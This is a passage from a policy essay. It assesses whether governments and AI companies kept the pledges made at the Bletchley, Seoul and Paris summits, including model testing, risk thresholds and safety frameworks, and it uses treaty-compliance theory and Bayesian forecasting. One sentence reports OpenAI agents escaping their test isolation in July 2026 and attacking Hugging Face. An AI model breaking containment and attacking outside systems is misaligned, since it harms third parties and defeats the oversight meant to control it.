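Even British access to new models turned out to depend on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) described this as a demand that the US government review the models first. Kelly's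 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies could again give the UK early access to their models, though that doesn't mean they have resumed doing so.

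American officials could argue that they had kept to the Bletchley wording throughout. The plan gives each government the main role in testing models developed in its own country, and cooperation with others is only "as appropriate". But the governments had also agreed to promote consistent approaches and work together, and the White House was asking companies to withhold models from its closest partner in that effort. This looks more like a short lapse than a clear breach.

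The secrecy of American testing may be a longer-lasting problem. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

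In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that staff at the American testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Governments at Bletchley had not promised to publish their testing methods or to keep the testers independent of politicians, so none of this breaks the plan. But it makes the American total of 40 evaluations harder to interpret, because outsiders know little about what the tests measured or what officials did with the results.

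### The missing thresholds

A risk threshold is a line beyond which a model would be too dangerous to build or release without further safeguards. A useful threshold needs a way to measure the model and a result that counts as crossing the line.

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to identify such thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and to define which capabilities could pose severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, but the proposals would not have been binding.

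The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* opens with stronger language, saying that nations had "signed up to developing proposals" and were agreeing for the first time to develop shared thresholds. It uses the word "ambition" only in a later paragraph. China attended the Seoul summit in person but is not among the countries listed under the statement.

In the statement, the ministers named help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as possible severe risks. They also listed things to consider when judging the risk, such as safeguards and foreseeable misuse. But they didn't decide how much help with weapons would be too much, or which test would show it.

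Six months later that work was unfinished. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the British institute was working with governments, companies and academics to "flesh out specific thresholds". No joint proposals seem to have been published before the Paris summit opened less than three months later, and the statement that countries signed there contains no thresholds.

Officials may have discussed a private draft, which would arguably satisfy the words "for consideration". Governments probably collaborated, and so kept the easier half of the pledge. But a shared threshold that companies and the public can't see would be of little use, and there is no sign that governments finished even a private one.

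The same ministers had looked forward to the full version of the report before the same summit. They had given both tasks the same amount of time, but only the report, and not the thresholds, came out by then.

Companies have since filled part of the gap, under pressure from lawmakers. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Both require companies to set thresholds but let each company choose its own. This is progress, but it is not what the ministers at Seoul intended, because two companies can still disagree about when the same capability becomes too dangerous.

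### Which companies published a framework

The companies made a firmer promise at Seoul than the governments did. Sixteen of them undertook to publish, by the Paris summit, safety frameworks focused on severe risks (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, AGORA policy archive, 2024). Each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would stay below them and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

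The commitments are voluntary. A company may change its approach but must explain the change publicly. Computer Weekly reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined the signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the Paris summit. They were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, according to MLex (2025).

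In September 2024 only four companies had published a framework, and one of them, Magic, had not yet signed the commitments, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) put the number at 12 by May 2025. The commitments probably contributed to the increase, because so many companies published within a few months of the deadline they had accepted. Some also updated their frameworks during 2025.

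The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names the 12:

| Signatories | Published a framework | No published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Four added in February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | MiniMax, 01.ai |

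Ten of the original 16 signatories and 12 of all 20 have published frameworks, about 60% either way. The 12 include the best-known American developers, so the published frameworks cover a larger share of frontier development than of signatories. But the eight that published nothing include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out. Some of the eight may have internal policies, but these would not meet their promise to publish.

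A company can also publish a framework that lacks what it promised to put in it. According to METR, nine of the 12 frameworks include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. Only six companies have all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that stricter standard, 6 of the 20 signatories had done what they said. (METR counts thresholds based on capabilities, and the commitments allow other kinds, so this may be slightly harsh.)

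*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the quality of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

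Those scores help explain why the Seoul commitments are so hard to enforce, but they don't measure whether companies kept them, since no signatory had promised to match the nuclear industry. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several also judged the risk of a model partly by what competitors had released. If every company judges risk that way, standards can fall without any company breaking its own rules.

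### Whether they followed it

To check whether a company follows its framework, an outsider needs to know what its tests found and who decided to release the model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* found in May 2025 that it was often unclear whether companies followed their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had by then committed to commission outside reviews of their compliance.

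Some evidence suggests that companies followed their rules when doing so was inconvenient. In 2025, for example, three companies adopted extra safeguards in case their models could help someone make a biological weapon. According to the November 2025 Key Update to the International AI Safety Report, these included tighter security and real-time monitoring. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the general public in 2026 is a stronger example of restraint. But these accounts come largely from the companies, and a business can have other reasons to limit access to a model.

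Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety testing at the time, although the Seoul signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. In August 2025 the activist group PauseAI UK released an open letter asking Google to clarify its commitment. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, was among those who signed it. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported concern among civil society groups that a new way of releasing models was letting the company fall short of its promises. The commitments set no deadline for such reports, but a report is most useful to the public when the model comes out.

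The failures of July 2026 are harder to classify. OpenAI had a published framework when its agents escaped their isolation during a test and attacked Hugging Face. The Seoul commitments are relevant because they cover risks during development as well as after release. OpenAI may have ignored its own rules, or it may have followed them and they were inadequate. Only the first would be a broken promise, though the second might worry the public just as much.

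The companies had promised to explain changes to their frameworks, so those changes provide a more direct test. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened over time "without clear justification". If they are right, those companies broke one of the few promises that an outsider can check by comparing two documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not break the Seoul commitment on outside evaluations when they withheld new models from British testers in September 2026. Under that commitment, a company should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by its home government, which for both companies is the United States.

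The law has begun to make some of these promises enforceable. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Vague wording in a framework may therefore protect a company from fines as well as from public criticism.

### The refusal to sign in Paris

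In February 2025 the United States and the UK declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government made nearly the opposite complaint, that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that China, which had not signed the Seoul Declaration, signed the Paris statement.

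The refusal did not break the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they had collapsed. Neither country had agreed to sign whatever the next summit produced, so by refusing they avoided new commitments and left the old ones as they were. The later American departure from the report did not break a promise either, since supporting one edition did not oblige a government to support the next.

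What the two governments did afterwards is better evidence. Both kept testing models, and they have the best-documented records on the Bletchley testing plan.

The refusal also cannot explain the missing thresholds, because all 27 countries and the EU had set themselves that deadline, and most of them did not object to the Paris statement.

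## Why the report was delivered

When ministers met in Seoul in May 2024, they expected to receive the full version of the report and proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The report was delivered, but the proposals apparently weren't. Five things plausibly explain the difference. The UK could produce the report alone, and the report didn't require any government to act differently. A summit was always approaching, no country could veto the text, and the UK may have intended to do the work whether or not it promised anything.

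Political scientists have argued over similar explanations for treaties since the 1990s. The comparison is loose because treaties are legally binding and the summit promises are not, but in both cases a government may keep a promise only because it was easy to keep.

### The UK could do it alone

A promise that depends on many governments can fail if any one of them doesn't do its part. Suppose, as an illustration, that each government has a 95% chance of doing its part. A task that needs all 28 parties to the Seoul ministerial statement would then succeed about 24% of the time (0.95 to the power of 28). This assumes that the governments' failures are unrelated and that the group can't carry on without a member that drops out. Neither assumption is quite true, but a task that needs many governments is still much riskier than a task that needs one.

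The UK needed little from anyone else to deliver the report, because it paid for it, chose the Chair and hosted the staff. In May 2024 its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, listed the interim report as one of its own "products", along with Inspect, its software for testing AI models.

If this explanation is right, the report should have survived a loss of interest elsewhere. The second edition did come out in time for the New Delhi summit, even though the United States had withdrawn its backing. Tasks that need several governments to agree should also fail more often, which fits the missing thresholds.

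*On Compliance*, an influential article on treaties by Chayes and Chayes (1993), helps explain why this matters. They argued that governments mostly mean to keep their agreements. Officials don't have time to reconsider every obligation, so they follow the agreed rule by default. Governments needn't sign treaties that conflict with their interests, and long negotiations help them work out what those interests are. Officials also feel obliged to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes presented this as a useful assumption, not a proven fact, because nobody can count every time a state kept or broke a treaty.

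They thought that when a government falls short of a commitment, the cause is usually vague wording, a lack of ability, or the time it takes to change an economy or a society, and less often deliberate cheating. Their discussion of ability is especially relevant to AI. Only states test nuclear weapons, so any government can keep a ban on atmospheric tests by not holding any. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide is much harder to keep, because the pollution comes from power stations and cars. The government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them.

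The promise of a report was like the test ban, since the UK controlled most of what it needed to keep that promise. The testing plan was more like the sulphur dioxide treaty, because the British institute could test a model before release only if the company handed it over. Vague wording and lack of time could explain the missing thresholds without anyone having acted in bad faith. Ministers wrote of an "ambition", gave the job to 27 countries and the EU together, and allowed less than nine months for a problem that scientists hadn't solved.

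The main counterexample is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It doesn't belong to any one government, yet its *Preliminary Report* came out within five months of its members starting their term. So a report doesn't have to be one government's project, though it probably needs somebody clearly responsible for finishing it.

### Nobody had to change course

A less flattering explanation is that the promise required so little that no government had a reason to break it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in general in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were replying to Chayes and Chayes and other scholars who were encouraged by how often states comply, even when nobody punishes violations.

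"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" argues that governments choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they have signed easy ones. It compares treaties to school concerts. A school board member who supports budget cuts goes to concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds equally few in both districts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play.

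To allow for difficulty, Downs and his colleagues looked at a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. By that measure, some famous agreements were shallow. SALT II, an arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, and its limits were close to what both sides had already planned.

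Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because they make cheating more tempting. In one example, Downs and colleagues imagined two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each can punish the other for cheating by raising its tariffs again. For a 5% cut, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. This implies that states can keep shallow promises without enforcement but will struggle to keep deep ones. Downs and colleagues saw this pattern in world trade and in European integration, where governments strengthened enforcement as they took on more demanding commitments.

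Most of the governments at Bletchley committed to very little when they promised a report. Each had to nominate one expert but did not have to accept the findings, and the rules barred the report from making policy recommendations. A week after Sunak proposed the idea in public, he announced that "the whole international community has agreed". Diplomats may have discussed it privately beforehand, but governments rarely accept a real constraint that quickly.

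The shallowness of the promise can't fully explain why the report was delivered, though. Proposals for thresholds would also have bound nobody, but they didn't appear. Some officials may have worried that a published number would be hard to ignore later. Countries don't seem to have found the Secretariat a permanent home either, although doing so wouldn't restrict anybody's AI policy. The United States didn't stay on the list of backers, even though staying would have required almost nothing of it.

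The testing plan complicates the picture further, because testing is expensive and the UK has a good record on it too. Sunak said in October 2023 that the UK had already invested £100 million in a taskforce on AI safety, about a hundred times the value of the known contracts for the report. This record doesn't refute Downs and his colleagues, because they define depth by how much an agreement changes what a state would have done anyway, not by its cost. The UK wanted to test models for its own reasons, so a promise to do it could be costly and still change very little.

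### There was always another summit

The summits in Seoul and Paris set deadlines for the promised report. If it had been missing when ministers and journalists gathered, the UK would have had to explain why in public. A deadline also gives writers a reason to stop revising.

Summit deadlines appear to have mattered. The interim report and both full editions each came out less than two weeks before a summit opened. The first full report is especially strong evidence of this, because it missed the UK's internal target of the end of 2024 but still came out before the postponed Paris summit, whose date was public.

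The Key Updates are a partial exception. Bengio's team published both in late 2025, when no summit was near, so the project could publish without one. But without a summit deadline, the first update was slow to appear.

Deadlines are a much weaker explanation for whether a promise is kept at all. The thresholds and the full report were both due at the Paris summit, and governments seem to have missed the date for the thresholds. Eight of the 20 companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks by then also missed it. The summit may have sped up those who were already working, but it didn't make the others start.

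### No country could block it

Bengio had the final say, so a government that disliked a passage could ask for a change or a footnote but couldn't hold up the report. This probably helped the report survive open disagreement twice, when Ireland's nominee published objections to the interim report and when the United States declined to back the second edition.

The American case is the more important one. If the second edition had needed unanimous approval, the United States could have delayed it past the New Delhi summit or demanded changes in return for its consent. It is unclear whether it would have done either, because no official has explained the decision. If it only wanted to leave, it would have had no reason to stay and obstruct.

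Texts that require agreement can still get finished. Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, and 87 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The IPCC delivers its climate assessments even though member states approve the summaries line by line. In Paris the United States and the UK refused to sign, and the other countries went ahead without them.

Governments that need to agree on a text more often delay or weaken it than fail to produce it. The New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the word "risk", whereas the second edition of the report has a chapter of more than 50 pages on it. If governments had had a veto, they might still have produced an AI report by 2026, but it would probably have been later or blander.

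A threshold has to identify a particular level of danger, so if governments can't agree on the level, they have no threshold to publish. They can still publish a statement, because it can leave out whatever they disagree about.

### The UK may have intended it anyway

The remaining explanation is that the UK had already decided to produce a report, and the promise was only an announcement of that decision. In that case, the report's delivery reflects the UK's existing plans and is not evidence that promises influence what governments do.

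von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined this problem using an obligation with unusually good records. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its treaty agree not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Von Stein had yearly data on up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted the article imposed restrictions in 26% of the observations, compared with 76% for the others, so the commitment appears to have worked very well.

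But many countries had changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If those who take it already differ from the rest, a simple comparison can't show what the drug did. Von Stein used a statistical model to allow for countries' hidden motives and concluded that the commitment had little effect of its own.

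The argument is close to that of Downs and his colleagues, who studied why states write easy treaties. Von Stein found that the states that sign a given treaty were largely the ones already inclined to follow it.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disagreed in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. Simmons, who had collected the data, had estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein's estimate was smaller, at 13 points, but not negligible. Simmons and Hopkins attributed most of the gap to other choices in the analysis, such as how to account for time. When they changed only the allowance for hidden motives in von Stein's model, the estimated effect fell from 13.7 points to 9.8 in the first year after a country's last restriction. They also argued that the model was statistically unsound. When they instead compared signatories with similar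 countries that hadn't signed, they got an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

Their theoretical objection matters more for the AI report. A treaty can attract countries that already want to comply and still keep them complying when their circumstances change. A government may also comply early because it plans to make a commitment and doesn't want to embarrass itself. Good behaviour before a promise can therefore be partly a result of the promise.

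Both parts of this debate apply to the UK. There is strong evidence that the UK had already planned the report before making the promise. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), the statement that contains the promise, announced that the UK "has commissioned" Bengio, so work had begun before the promise was public. In his speech a week earlier, Sunak had proposed the report and announced that the government was publishing its own analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. A government already publishing such analysis might well have commissioned a scientific report without anyone else's agreement.

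But Simmons and Hopkins would also expect the early start. The UK was about to host a summit and needed it to produce a visible result. Officials may have approached Bengio because Sunak was going to make the promise, in which case the intention and the promise were parts of the same plan.

The UK's later actions better show how much it wanted the report. On a strict reading, the Bletchley promise required only one, but the Labour government paid for a second edition, with a writers' contract worth more than three times the first. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, wrote in the foreword to Bengio and colleagues' second edition that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and help to spread prosperity, whereas Sunak had mainly presented the report as a response to danger. If two governments with different priorities both found the report useful, the UK may have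 needed little pressure to keep producing it.

The promise may still have helped, because Labour inherited a project that other countries had been told to expect, and cancelling it would have been awkward. The UK could have published a report without those countries' agreement, but it could hardly have called it international.

### Comparing the report with other promises

The report had all five advantages, so its success can't show which of them mattered. Other promises and projects had only some of these advantages, so they are more informative on this question.

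| Promise or project | Could one government do it? | Free of new constraints? | Summit or similar deadline? | Safe from a veto? | Already intended? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delivered |
| Second edition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Delivered |
| British model testing | Yes, if companies cooperated | Mostly | No | Not from companies | Yes | Largely done |
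| UN panel's preliminary report | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the UN had created the panel | Delivered |
| Permanent home for the Secretariat | No | Yes | No | No, it needed agreement | Unclear | Apparently stalled |
| Shared risk thresholds | No | Formally, yes | Yes | No, they needed agreement | Partly | Apparently missed |

The second edition and the Secretariat's permanent home make the most useful comparison because they belong to the same project, involve many of the same people and constrain governments equally little. The UK and Bengio could finish the second edition by themselves, whereas the permanent home depended on an agreement among countries. Just over a year after the UK government agreed to provide the Secretariat in the meantime, PR Newswire's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) still placed it in the British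 institute. There is no sign of an agreement since.

Even this comparison is imperfect. Countries had no deadline for choosing a home, and little reason to hurry while the UK was willing to host the staff. The creation of the UN panel may also have made some wonder whether the report needed a separate home. If countries have privately settled the matter, the comparison is much weaker.

Comparing the full report with the thresholds is a better way to judge the effect of deadlines, because both were due at the Paris summit. Only the report appeared, so the summit's date can't have been enough to ensure delivery. But the thresholds differed from the report in at least two ways, since they needed agreement among governments and were scientifically harder.

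Chayes and Chayes would probably attribute the failure to vague wording and limited ability, while Downs and his colleagues would suspect that governments were avoiding a commitment that might one day go against their interests. If ability was the main obstacle, more expertise should have helped. The British institute tested many more models during 2025, but no shared thresholds seem to have followed. The EU and California introduced rules on thresholds and backed them with law, as Downs and his colleagues would expect, but they let each company set its own thresholds. This somewhat favours the explanation from Downs and his colleagues, though it isn't decisive, because testing more models doesn't settle how much danger is acceptable.

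The report can't have depended only on Sunak's personal enthusiasm, since he left office before the full version appeared. That rules out one narrow version of the idea that the work was already intended. But the change of government in the UK doesn't help much in judging the other explanations, because a new government can easily continue a cheap project that one country can complete alone.

The loss of American support shows that the report didn't need the backing of every country, or even of the one with the leading AI companies. Similarly, the General Assembly created the UN panel by resolution and appointed its members over American opposition. Many governments were involved, but one government's objection couldn't stop the others. Being able to go ahead without everyone's consent therefore seems to matter more than having a single government in charge.

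### What the comparison can't settle

Two of the explanations are nearly impossible to separate using British examples, because governments tend to promise things they can do alone when they already intend to do them. The report and the testing programme both fit this pattern, since Sunak proposed the report and announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech. Separating the explanations would require a promise that a government could keep alone but had no prior wish to keep, and none of the pledges examined here is clearly of that kind.

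It is also hard to tell how much the lack of a veto mattered once the UK had taken charge. A government that pays for a report and appoints its Chair is unlikely to give 30 others the power to block it. The American departure is the only known case in which a veto might have changed the outcome, and it is unclear whether the United States would have used one.

Countries as far apart as China and the United States were probably able to agree to the report at Bletchley because it required almost nothing of them. A report with the power to set rules would have been much harder to agree on, although nobody at the summit tested this by proposing one.

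The report was probably delivered mainly because the UK and Bengio could finish it without further agreement from anyone. Deadlines explain when it was delivered better than why, and so many countries agreed to it because the commitment required little of them. The UK's existing intention to produce the report may have mattered as much as its ability to act alone, and the available evidence can't rule this out.

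### Can a cheap report lead to costlier agreements?

A defender of the report could accept all this and reply that governments have to start somewhere, and that an easy promise may be worth making if it prepares them for a harder one.

Chayes and Chayes argued that governments may settle for a looser agreement when they doubt that they can enforce strict rules. They thought that such agreements, which critics dismiss as the lowest common denominator, could be the beginning of "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem". They also described how scientific work came before environmental negotiations. The first international conference on the ozone layer took place in 1977, eight years before governments adopted the Vienna Convention to protect it. The IPCC worked for two years before formal negotiations on climate change opened in February 1991.

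British officials had a similar sequence in mind for AI. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government wrote that it expected its new institute's research to "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". In 2024 the AI Security Institute described the report as the baseline and said the next step was to define "tomorrow's red lines". Countries were to agree in advance which harms they feared and how to detect them, so that they could respond quickly if the risks grew.

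Three years after Bletchley, governments have the baseline but no shared red lines. It is too early to call this a failure by the standard of the ozone negotiations. But the problem AI poses changes every few months, unlike ozone depletion, and a treaty that takes eight years to prepare could arrive long after the AI systems it was meant to cover.

The environmental examples are also less encouraging than they look. Downs and his colleagues used the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which built on the Vienna Convention, as an example of a shallow agreement. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments had ratified it, and one analysis they cited found that polluters were willing to make those cuts voluntarily. On this view, the science may have persuaded countries and companies to act, but the treaty mostly recorded what they had already decided to do. But governments strengthened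 the protocol in London in 1990, so an agreement that starts out shallow can become more demanding.

The AI report also lacks a benefit that Chayes and Chayes attributed to making treaties, which is that governments learn from the process. Before the ozone talks in Vienna, for example, the US State Department had to clear its position with the departments of Commerce and Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies. Officials across the government had to understand the problem and decide what they wanted. For the AI report, each government nominates one person to comment, who may not even work for the government. This makes the report much easier to finish, but it leaves most ministries with little reason to work out a position.

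The best argument for the report as preparation is that it could shorten a later negotiation. Governments that wanted to set a threshold for AI help with biological weapons could start from its summary of the evidence and the gaps, and from a vocabulary their experts already share, instead of first arguing about what AI can do. Specialists in the Brookings discussion credited the report with helping international forums agree on the main risks.

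But a shared list of risks doesn't make breaking an agreement about them less tempting. If Downs and his colleagues are right, a government that fears losing its lead in AI will want to know how others would detect cheating and what they would do about it. The report can help with detection by assessing how well tests work, but it can't punish cheating, and the summits haven't agreed on a punishment.

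A report that is easy for governments to deliver could even delay a more difficult agreement if they treat it as a substitute. There is only slight evidence of this. Kyle cited the report to Parliament mainly as proof that the government had kept its word. This was true, but it didn't commit ministers to act on anything in the report. It would be more worrying if governments answered calls for thresholds by pointing to the next edition.

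## What the case tells a forecaster about other pledges

The UK and Bengio delivered the report they had promised. How much that success should raise a forecaster's confidence in another AI pledge depends on what the pledge has in common with the report. Some simple calculations with made-up probabilities illustrate this.

### Counting successes

A forecaster who knows nothing about how often a certain kind of promise is kept might treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next promise will be kept is then one more than the number kept so far, divided by two more than the number of past promises. That chance is 1/2 when there are no past promises and rises to 2/3 after one is kept.

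Bengio's team had put out five publications by February 2026, counting the interim report and the two Key Updates. With five successes in five attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that the next attempt will succeed.

That estimate is too generous, because the formula treats the five as separate tests. They shared a Chair, a host and a main funder, so a single decision could have stopped several of them. If the new British government had cancelled the project in July 2024, four of the five would never have appeared. The count also leaves out any failures that stayed private. Nobody had publicly promised the Key Updates at Bletchley, so outsiders might not have known if the team had planned a third one and dropped it.

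The five publications therefore count as more than one test but fewer than five, so the forecast is between 2/3 and 6/7. This range applies only to the same team's next publication.

### Does success carry over?

Forecasting whether governments will keep a conduct pledge requires a view about why they keep promises. Suppose they may be generally reliable, with a 0.9 chance of keeping any AI pledge. Or they may keep only easy promises, with a 0.9 chance of delivering a report but a 0.2 chance of keeping a conduct pledge. A forecaster who finds these two possibilities equally likely should give the next conduct pledge a 0.55 chance of being kept, the average of 0.9 and 0.2.

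Then the report comes out. This had a probability of 0.9 under both hypotheses, so it favours neither, and the forecast for the conduct pledge stays at 0.55. A broken conduct pledge is much more informative, because it had a probability of only 0.1 if governments are generally reliable, but 0.8 if they keep only promises that are easy to keep. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are generally reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 0.11.

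| Evidence | Chance that governments are generally reliable | Forecast for the next conduct pledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Report delivered | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Report delivered, one conduct pledge broken | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Report delivered, one conduct pledge kept | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Report delivered, one conduct pledge kept and one broken | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Neither hypothesis fits the record well. The UK and the United States largely kept the expensive testing plan, but the threshold proposals, which are more like a report, apparently never appeared.

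A third hypothesis, which fits better, is that governments have a 0.9 chance of keeping a promise when willing governments can go ahead without the others, and a 0.2 chance when everyone has to agree on the result. Inventing a hypothesis to fit known results is easy, so this one should start with a low probability, say 10%, with 45% for each of the others. The delivered report, the testing and the missing thresholds together raise it to 59%. General reliability ends at 33%, and the remaining hypothesis at 7%.

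But that calculation counts the threshold proposals as easy promises. If governments saw them as, in effect, a burdensome commitment, the easy-promises and joint-agreement hypotheses tie at 39%. Three pledges are too few to settle this, but promises made outside the AI summits can provide more evidence.

### Other promised assessments

At least three other assessments requested by governments have appeared. The IPCC, founded in 1988, completed its first report on climate change in 1990, in time for the Second World Climate Conference that autumn.

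The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report five days before the July 2026 meeting in Geneva that the report was meant to inform. Like Bengio's team in 2024, the panel met its first deadline with a version labelled provisional. It plans its next annual report for a second meeting, in New York in May 2027.

The third example comes from the G20, a group of large economies. At Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, its leaders asked for a review of the group's work since 2008, with recommendations for 2026 onward. South Africa, which held the 2025 presidency, took responsibility for publishing the review. The *G20@20 Review Report* (2025) came out on 5 December 2025, according to the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto. That was in time for 2026 but too late for the November 2025 leaders' summit.

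Counting the AI report, all four of the promised assessments appeared, so Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance, or 83%, that the next one will too. The true figure is probably a little lower, because Bengio helped to lead two of the four and because an assessment that never appeared is much harder to find than one that did.

### How well G7 and G20 members keep their pledges

Researchers at the University of Toronto also score how well governments keep the promises they make at G7 and G20 summits. Each member gets +1 for full compliance with a pledge, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. The researchers convert the averages into percentages, so a government that has partly complied gets 50%.

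The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average compliance of 80% for 20 of the 148 pledges made at the G7's 2025 summit in Canada. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives 70% for 13 of the 174 pledges made in Rio.

These percentages aren't the chance that a government keeps its word. Of the 160 individual scores behind the G7's 80%, 106 (66%) are for full compliance. The G20's share is about half (135 of 272). Only 6% of the G7 scores and 9% of the G20 scores are for outright failure. The rest are for partial compliance, which would count as a no on a strict forecasting question.

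The averages also conceal large differences between kinds of pledge:

| Pledge | Summit | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Promote investment in quantum technology | G7, 2025 | 100% |
| Help small firms adopt AI | G7, 2025 | 88% |
| Support people whom foreign governments target abroad | G7, 2025 | 75% |
| Foster a common understanding of that problem | G7, 2025 | 56% |
| Develop a shared roadmap for critical minerals markets | G7, 2025 | 31% |
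| Work with digital platforms on transparency | G20, 2024 | 79% |
| Cut greenhouse gas emissions | G20, 2024 | 67% |
| Reform global institutions | G20, 2024 | 52% |

The minerals roadmap has the lowest score of all 20 G7 pledges. No member complied fully, and France, Germany and Japan each scored −1. The roadmap was a document, so its low score is evidence against the idea that governments are good at documents and bad at conduct. It was supposed to contain criteria that would serve as "a minimum threshold" for these markets, so it closely resembles the AI thresholds promised at Seoul, which also required governments to agree on where to set a limit.

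Most of the high scores went to pledges that each member could carry out at home. This supports the joint-agreement hypothesis, but those pledges may instead have scored well because they required little effort. A pledge to "promote" or "support" something is easy to satisfy, and most G7 governments would probably have invested in quantum technology without a summit. The G20 researchers also prefer pledges on which members can make measurable progress within a year, which excludes some of the hardest ones.

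The subject of a pledge seems to matter less. *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 Évian summit, gives a long-run G7 average of 78% for all subjects and 85% for macroeconomic policy. Energy also averages 85%, climate 74% and trade 70%. (Averages over many pledges always vary less than single pledges do, so this comparison is rough.)

Which government made the promise matters more. The UK scored 90% on the G7 pledges and 88% on the G20 ones, while the United States scored 73% and 27%. These scores are useful for forecasting pledges that depend on one country, but a good British score won't help much in forecasting a text that needs American consent.

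### A checklist for open pledges

Five questions follow from these comparisons, roughly in order of importance. The table applies them to one expected publication and three proposals that were open in early December 2026.

| Question | Third edition of the report | UK's Manchester Compact | UN framework proposed by Guterres | Paris Call incident alerts |
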